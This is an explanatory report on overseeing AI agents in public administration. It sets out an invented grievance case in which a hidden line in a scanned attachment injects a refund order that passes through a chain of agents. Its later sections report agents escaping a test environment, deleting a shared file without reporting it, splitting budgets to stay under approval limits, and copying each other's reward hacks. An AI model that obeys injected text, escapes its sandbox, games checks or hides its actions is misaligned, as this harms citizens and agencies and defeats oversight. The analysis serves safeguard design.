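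The same freedom could also hurt her. The agent might tell the employer that she is under investigation, hold back her June payment while it waits for a reply, or treat a week's silence as proof of the debt. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, call such choices "discretionary micro-decisions". Each takes effect as soon as the agent makes it. The email to the employer could lead to Marta losing her job, but the rule against automated execution doesn't obviously cover it, because there is no finding about her yet to execute.

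An agent's work therefore has no single point where decision ends and execution begins. The agent moves from deciding to acting each time it uses a tool, and the government agency has to choose which of these actions need a person's approval. It can't sensibly choose all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action", so a system that needed approval for every action would not be an agent under that definition.

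### A refund that nobody decided on

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through an invented case in the revenue department of an Indian state. Three agents handle citizens' grievances under a tahsildar, a local revenue official:

1. An intake agent reads each grievance and its attachments and classifies it.
2. A department agent looks up the land record and the history of the file, then drafts a response.
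3. An action agent updates the record, refunds fees of up to 5,000 rupees where the rules allow it, and sends the notice.

One grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing a line that people can't see but a language model can read. The line contains a claim that the citizen has already won the case and an order to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The department agent treats this summary like any other case document, so it prepares a closure and sends the action agent a payment request. The action agent has the refund tool and is about to send the money.

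In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a model reads some text as data and then follows it as an instruction. Every agent in the chain did roughly what its designers intended, but each handoff made the instruction look more official. It began as a sentence in a stranger's scanned document and reached the action agent looking like a request from the department.

The book separates three events that are easy to confuse. A model produces the words "process the refund", a planning component sets this as the next step, and a tool runs with credentials that can move money. A human approval step between the second and third events would have held the payment until the tahsildar acted.

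It is less clear that the tahsildar would have refused. She would have seen a tidy draft with the matter described as settled, and if she had opened the scan to check, she would have found nothing odd. She would have caught the fraud only by looking for the settlement itself, in an order or a file note, and finding none.

The term *qualification attrition*, from Hill's (2026) *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes what went wrong before the draft reached her. Assumptions and doubts drop out as work passes from one contributor to the next, until the person who signs can't see what the recommendation rests on. Hill doesn't test this theory, but it fits this case well. The qualification that mattered, "according to the citizen's own attachment", could easily have disappeared in the first summary.

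One remedy is to label every message between agents with the origin of its instructions, and to keep the label whenever an agent summarizes the message. The tahsildar's screen could then show that the refund is based on text from an attachment. According to the book, the two main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other don't include such a label, so the department would have to add it.

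The book's stronger remedy is to let an agent pass on only the powers it holds. In the redesigned system, no agent below the tahsildar holds the power to pay. When the department agent asks the action agent for a refund and an update to the record, the system grants only the update, so the payment can't happen even if no one recognises the attack. The system also logs the refused request, because asking for a power the chain never had suggests that the instruction came from outside.

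This redesign builds the rule about execution into the software, with the rule's usual drawback that the tahsildar must now release every genuine refund. The action agent can still update records, so the hidden line might still get the file closed. If the scan came from the other side in a land dispute, closing the file would do more damage than the refund.

Long chains of agents make all this worse. Let *ε* be the chance that a handoff asks for more power than the sender holds. If nothing checks the handoffs, the chance that the final act exceeds the original authority after *k* of them is

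1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

With *ε* at 8%, the figure is 22.1% after three handoffs and 48.7% after eight. If every handoff refuses 95% of the excess requests, the figure after eight falls to 3.16%, and a further check just before the tool runs, which stops 90% of what remains, lowers it to 0.32%. The book's inputs are illustrative, and the formula treats handoffs as independent, which would be wrong if one attacker had planted text that every agent reads. Permissions also don't prevent drift, in which agents gradually reinterpret the task without asking for more power. In the same illustration, drift affects about 34% of tasks after eight handoffs.

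### Approving acts, policies or permissions

Suppose the department's agents finish 1,000 grievances a day. They close a file in every case, and 100 cases also involve a refund. An official needs ten minutes to check a case properly and works seven and a half hours a day. The department could have someone approve every consequential act, approve a policy for a class of acts and monitor the exceptions, or limit the agents to acts the department can reverse.

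| Option | What still needs an official | Control it keeps | Speed it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every consequential act | All 1,000 cases, which takes about 22 officials | A person authorises each effect before it happens | Research and drafting are fast, but every result waits |
| Approve a policy and monitor exceptions | Perhaps 60 unusual cases, which takes one or two officials | Someone chooses the general rule and can change it, but nobody sees most individual effects beforehand | Nearly all of it |
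| Allow only reversible acts | The 100 refunds, which take just over two officials | The department can undo whatever an agent does alone | Closures are immediate and refunds wait |

Having an official approve every act keeps a person in the loop, but with this many cases the review is likely to be weak. Agents can also cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. In the book's example, an agent looks up an employee, reads a payroll record and changes a bank account. An official shown only the last step would see a routine change of details, so the screen would need to show the whole sequence and the reason for it.

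The policy option failed in the grievance case. Somebody had already authorised the action agent to refund up to 5,000 rupees where the rules allowed it, and the hidden line contained a request for exactly 5,000. According to the book's legal analysis, such a refund falls within the authority the department gave, even though its premise was false, and a court would probably hold the department to it.

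A better policy would have referred a refund to an official whenever the instruction for it came from an attachment. It would also need a cap on totals. The book describes a hypothetical case in which two procurement agents learn to split a budget so that neither reaches the amount that requires a person's approval. A limit on each purchase would not catch this.

Like the standing order at Marta's agency, a policy is weak authorisation if whoever approved it couldn't foresee what the system would do. Foreseeing this is especially hard when an agent chooses its own steps. According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

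The third option depends on knowing which acts are reversible. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank agents on two scales of five levels. Autonomy runs from an agent that carries out single commands to one that works alone while a person watches. What they call agency, meaning the agent's reach, runs as follows:

- reasoning over text that someone supplies
- using safe local tools
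- reading outside sources
- writing drafts and other entries that are cheap to undo
- making final submissions, changes to official records, and payments

Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent does alone, the less access it should have. They think a powerful agent can work even under strict rules if a person triggers every step, and so can an agent that runs by itself but has read-only access. The rule about execution would allow both. They see the highest barriers for an agent with full access and full autonomy.

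They also describe *write staging*, a way to separate deciding from acting again. The agent writes to a provisional record, and a separate step makes the entry official. At Marta's agency, the agent could enter a pending deduction of 300 euros that has no effect until an official confirms it. If the agent got the month wrong, the agency could discard the entry and Marta would still get her full payment.

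However, people disagree about what counts as reversible. Safin and Balta classify an email that sends a document to the responsible office as reversible, noting that the recipients can correct a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people still read recalled emails, and it counts serving a notice as irreversible, along with paying money and deleting a record. If the revenue department followed the book's classification and every closure came with a notice, all 1,000 cases would go back to an official and the third option would be as slow as the first.

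Limits on permissions also have to hold when the model tries to exceed them. Safin and Balta therefore want each tool to check requests itself and reject forbidden ones, whatever the model's instructions say. This works only if the agent can't get around the tool. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Few benefit agencies would give an agent a task like that, but the limits they set also depend on the system that enforces them.

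### What public bodies allow

Laws that restrict automated decisions also apply to agents, though they mostly refer to effects and kinds of decision. The EU's AI Act doesn't define an agent, and it treats one as high-risk only if it is put to a high-risk use. An agent that judged benefit claims would clearly count as AI and be high-risk. But the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, and even then won't require a person to approve each act beforehand. Germany's general rule against fully automatic discretionary rulings would exclude much of what makes agents attractive, since they can handle cases that need judgement. These laws largely leave each agency to decide whether an email to an employer or a change of status needs approval.

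Safin and Balta describe an unnamed public-sector organisation that uses agents to handle incoming letters, emails and receipts. The agents summarise each item, explain the proposed classification and email the item to the responsible unit. In one version, an expert had to confirm every dispatch. Safin and Balta say that as the classifier became more accurate, errors became too rare to justify checking every item, though they don't give the error rate. The live system therefore omits this step, and experts see only the items on which the classifier's confidence is low. If the classifier is confident but wrong, no expert sees the mistake before the item is sent, which may be acceptable for internal post but wouldn't be for deductions.

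Their second example is a tool that matches applicants with public funding programmes. An agent turns each programme's written criteria into executable rules and stores them in a database, and nobody approves the individual rules. Although the tool pays out no money, one badly written rule could hide a programme from everyone entitled to it. Bovens and Zouridis worried that discretion had passed from officials to system designers, and here part of it has passed from the designers to an agent.

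Agencies may not be well organised to supervise AI agents after approving them. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units had power over digital projects, including vetoes. They used it at particular moments, such as the start of a project or the addition of a new kind of data, and generally not after approval. Relations with project teams were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before showing them to these units. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

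Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents need continuous oversight. Agents produce so many events that referring each one to a separate compliance unit would cost too much, so the departments that use them must do more of the supervising, with some central control. But the officials described staff outside the digital units as overworked and short of technical skills.

The study is small, and its participants came from a course on AI that the first author coordinated. The interviews covered how agencies govern digital projects in general, so the study's conclusions about agents are inferred. If the inference is right, it weakens the case for the policy option, which depends on someone watching after the approval.

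Others think governments should move faster. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents could change ten layers of government and public administration. Luukas Ilves was Estonia's chief information officer, and Manuel Kilian runs the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, they presented a longer edition in Tallinn in October 2025, covering twelve functions of government. The project's website, also called The Agentic State, includes a promise of "better services, faster decisions and more accountable institutions" and the statement that "acting now is essential".

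The agent that phoned or emailed Marta's employer would provide a better and faster service. The promise of accountability is less obvious but not absurd, because an agent can log every source it read and every tool it used, which few officials do. Such a log would show where the refund instruction came from, but somebody has to read it, and it doesn't give anyone the authority to answer for the payment. The first edition calls itself a starting point for discussion and experiment, which seems the right way to take it. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), though sympathetic, warns that governments without good evidence risk investing in the wrong places and launching pilots that never grow.

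### How often do agents break the rules?

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. An agent in a revenue department might similarly reduce the backlog by closing grievances without resolving them.

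A gap this wide shows that the choice of model matters a lot. Smaller differences are weaker evidence because the scores are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

An agency can't predict 800 wrongful acts by multiplying 0.8% by its 100,000 cases, because the 25 scenarios aren't a sample of its work. They also test only for cheating, so an honest mistake, such as putting Marta's wages in the wrong month, wouldn't affect an agent's score.

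Cheating is also a different weakness from the one in the grievance case, where the agents followed instructions from the wrong person. Gray Swan tests resistance to hidden instructions separately, and models rank differently on that test. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, although Faisal reports cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5% for them. So an agency that chose a model for its low cheating rate wouldn't necessarily get one that ignored the instruction hidden in the scan.

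Tests closer to administrative work are scarce. Rystrøm and colleagues checked 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, using a language model whose classifications experts had validated. They looked for benchmarks that use realistic public-sector tasks, cover a whole process, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. None met all of these criteria.

Misconduct is hard to measure in any setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review everything an agent did and flag actions that go beyond the task or break its rules. It treats the results as a lower bound on misconduct because the model can miss some. An agency that approved a policy and relied on software to find the exceptions would also risk missing some.

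Most of these figures describe agents working alone, but the revenue department's agents share files. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

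Rejecting the cheat offered little protection. Most agents copied one even when it was labelled as failed, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Vaid didn't test refusals by human officials, but an agent that reads a shared file may respond to them similarly. If the tahsildar refuses a bad closure, the department should probably also remove the draft from the files its other agents read.
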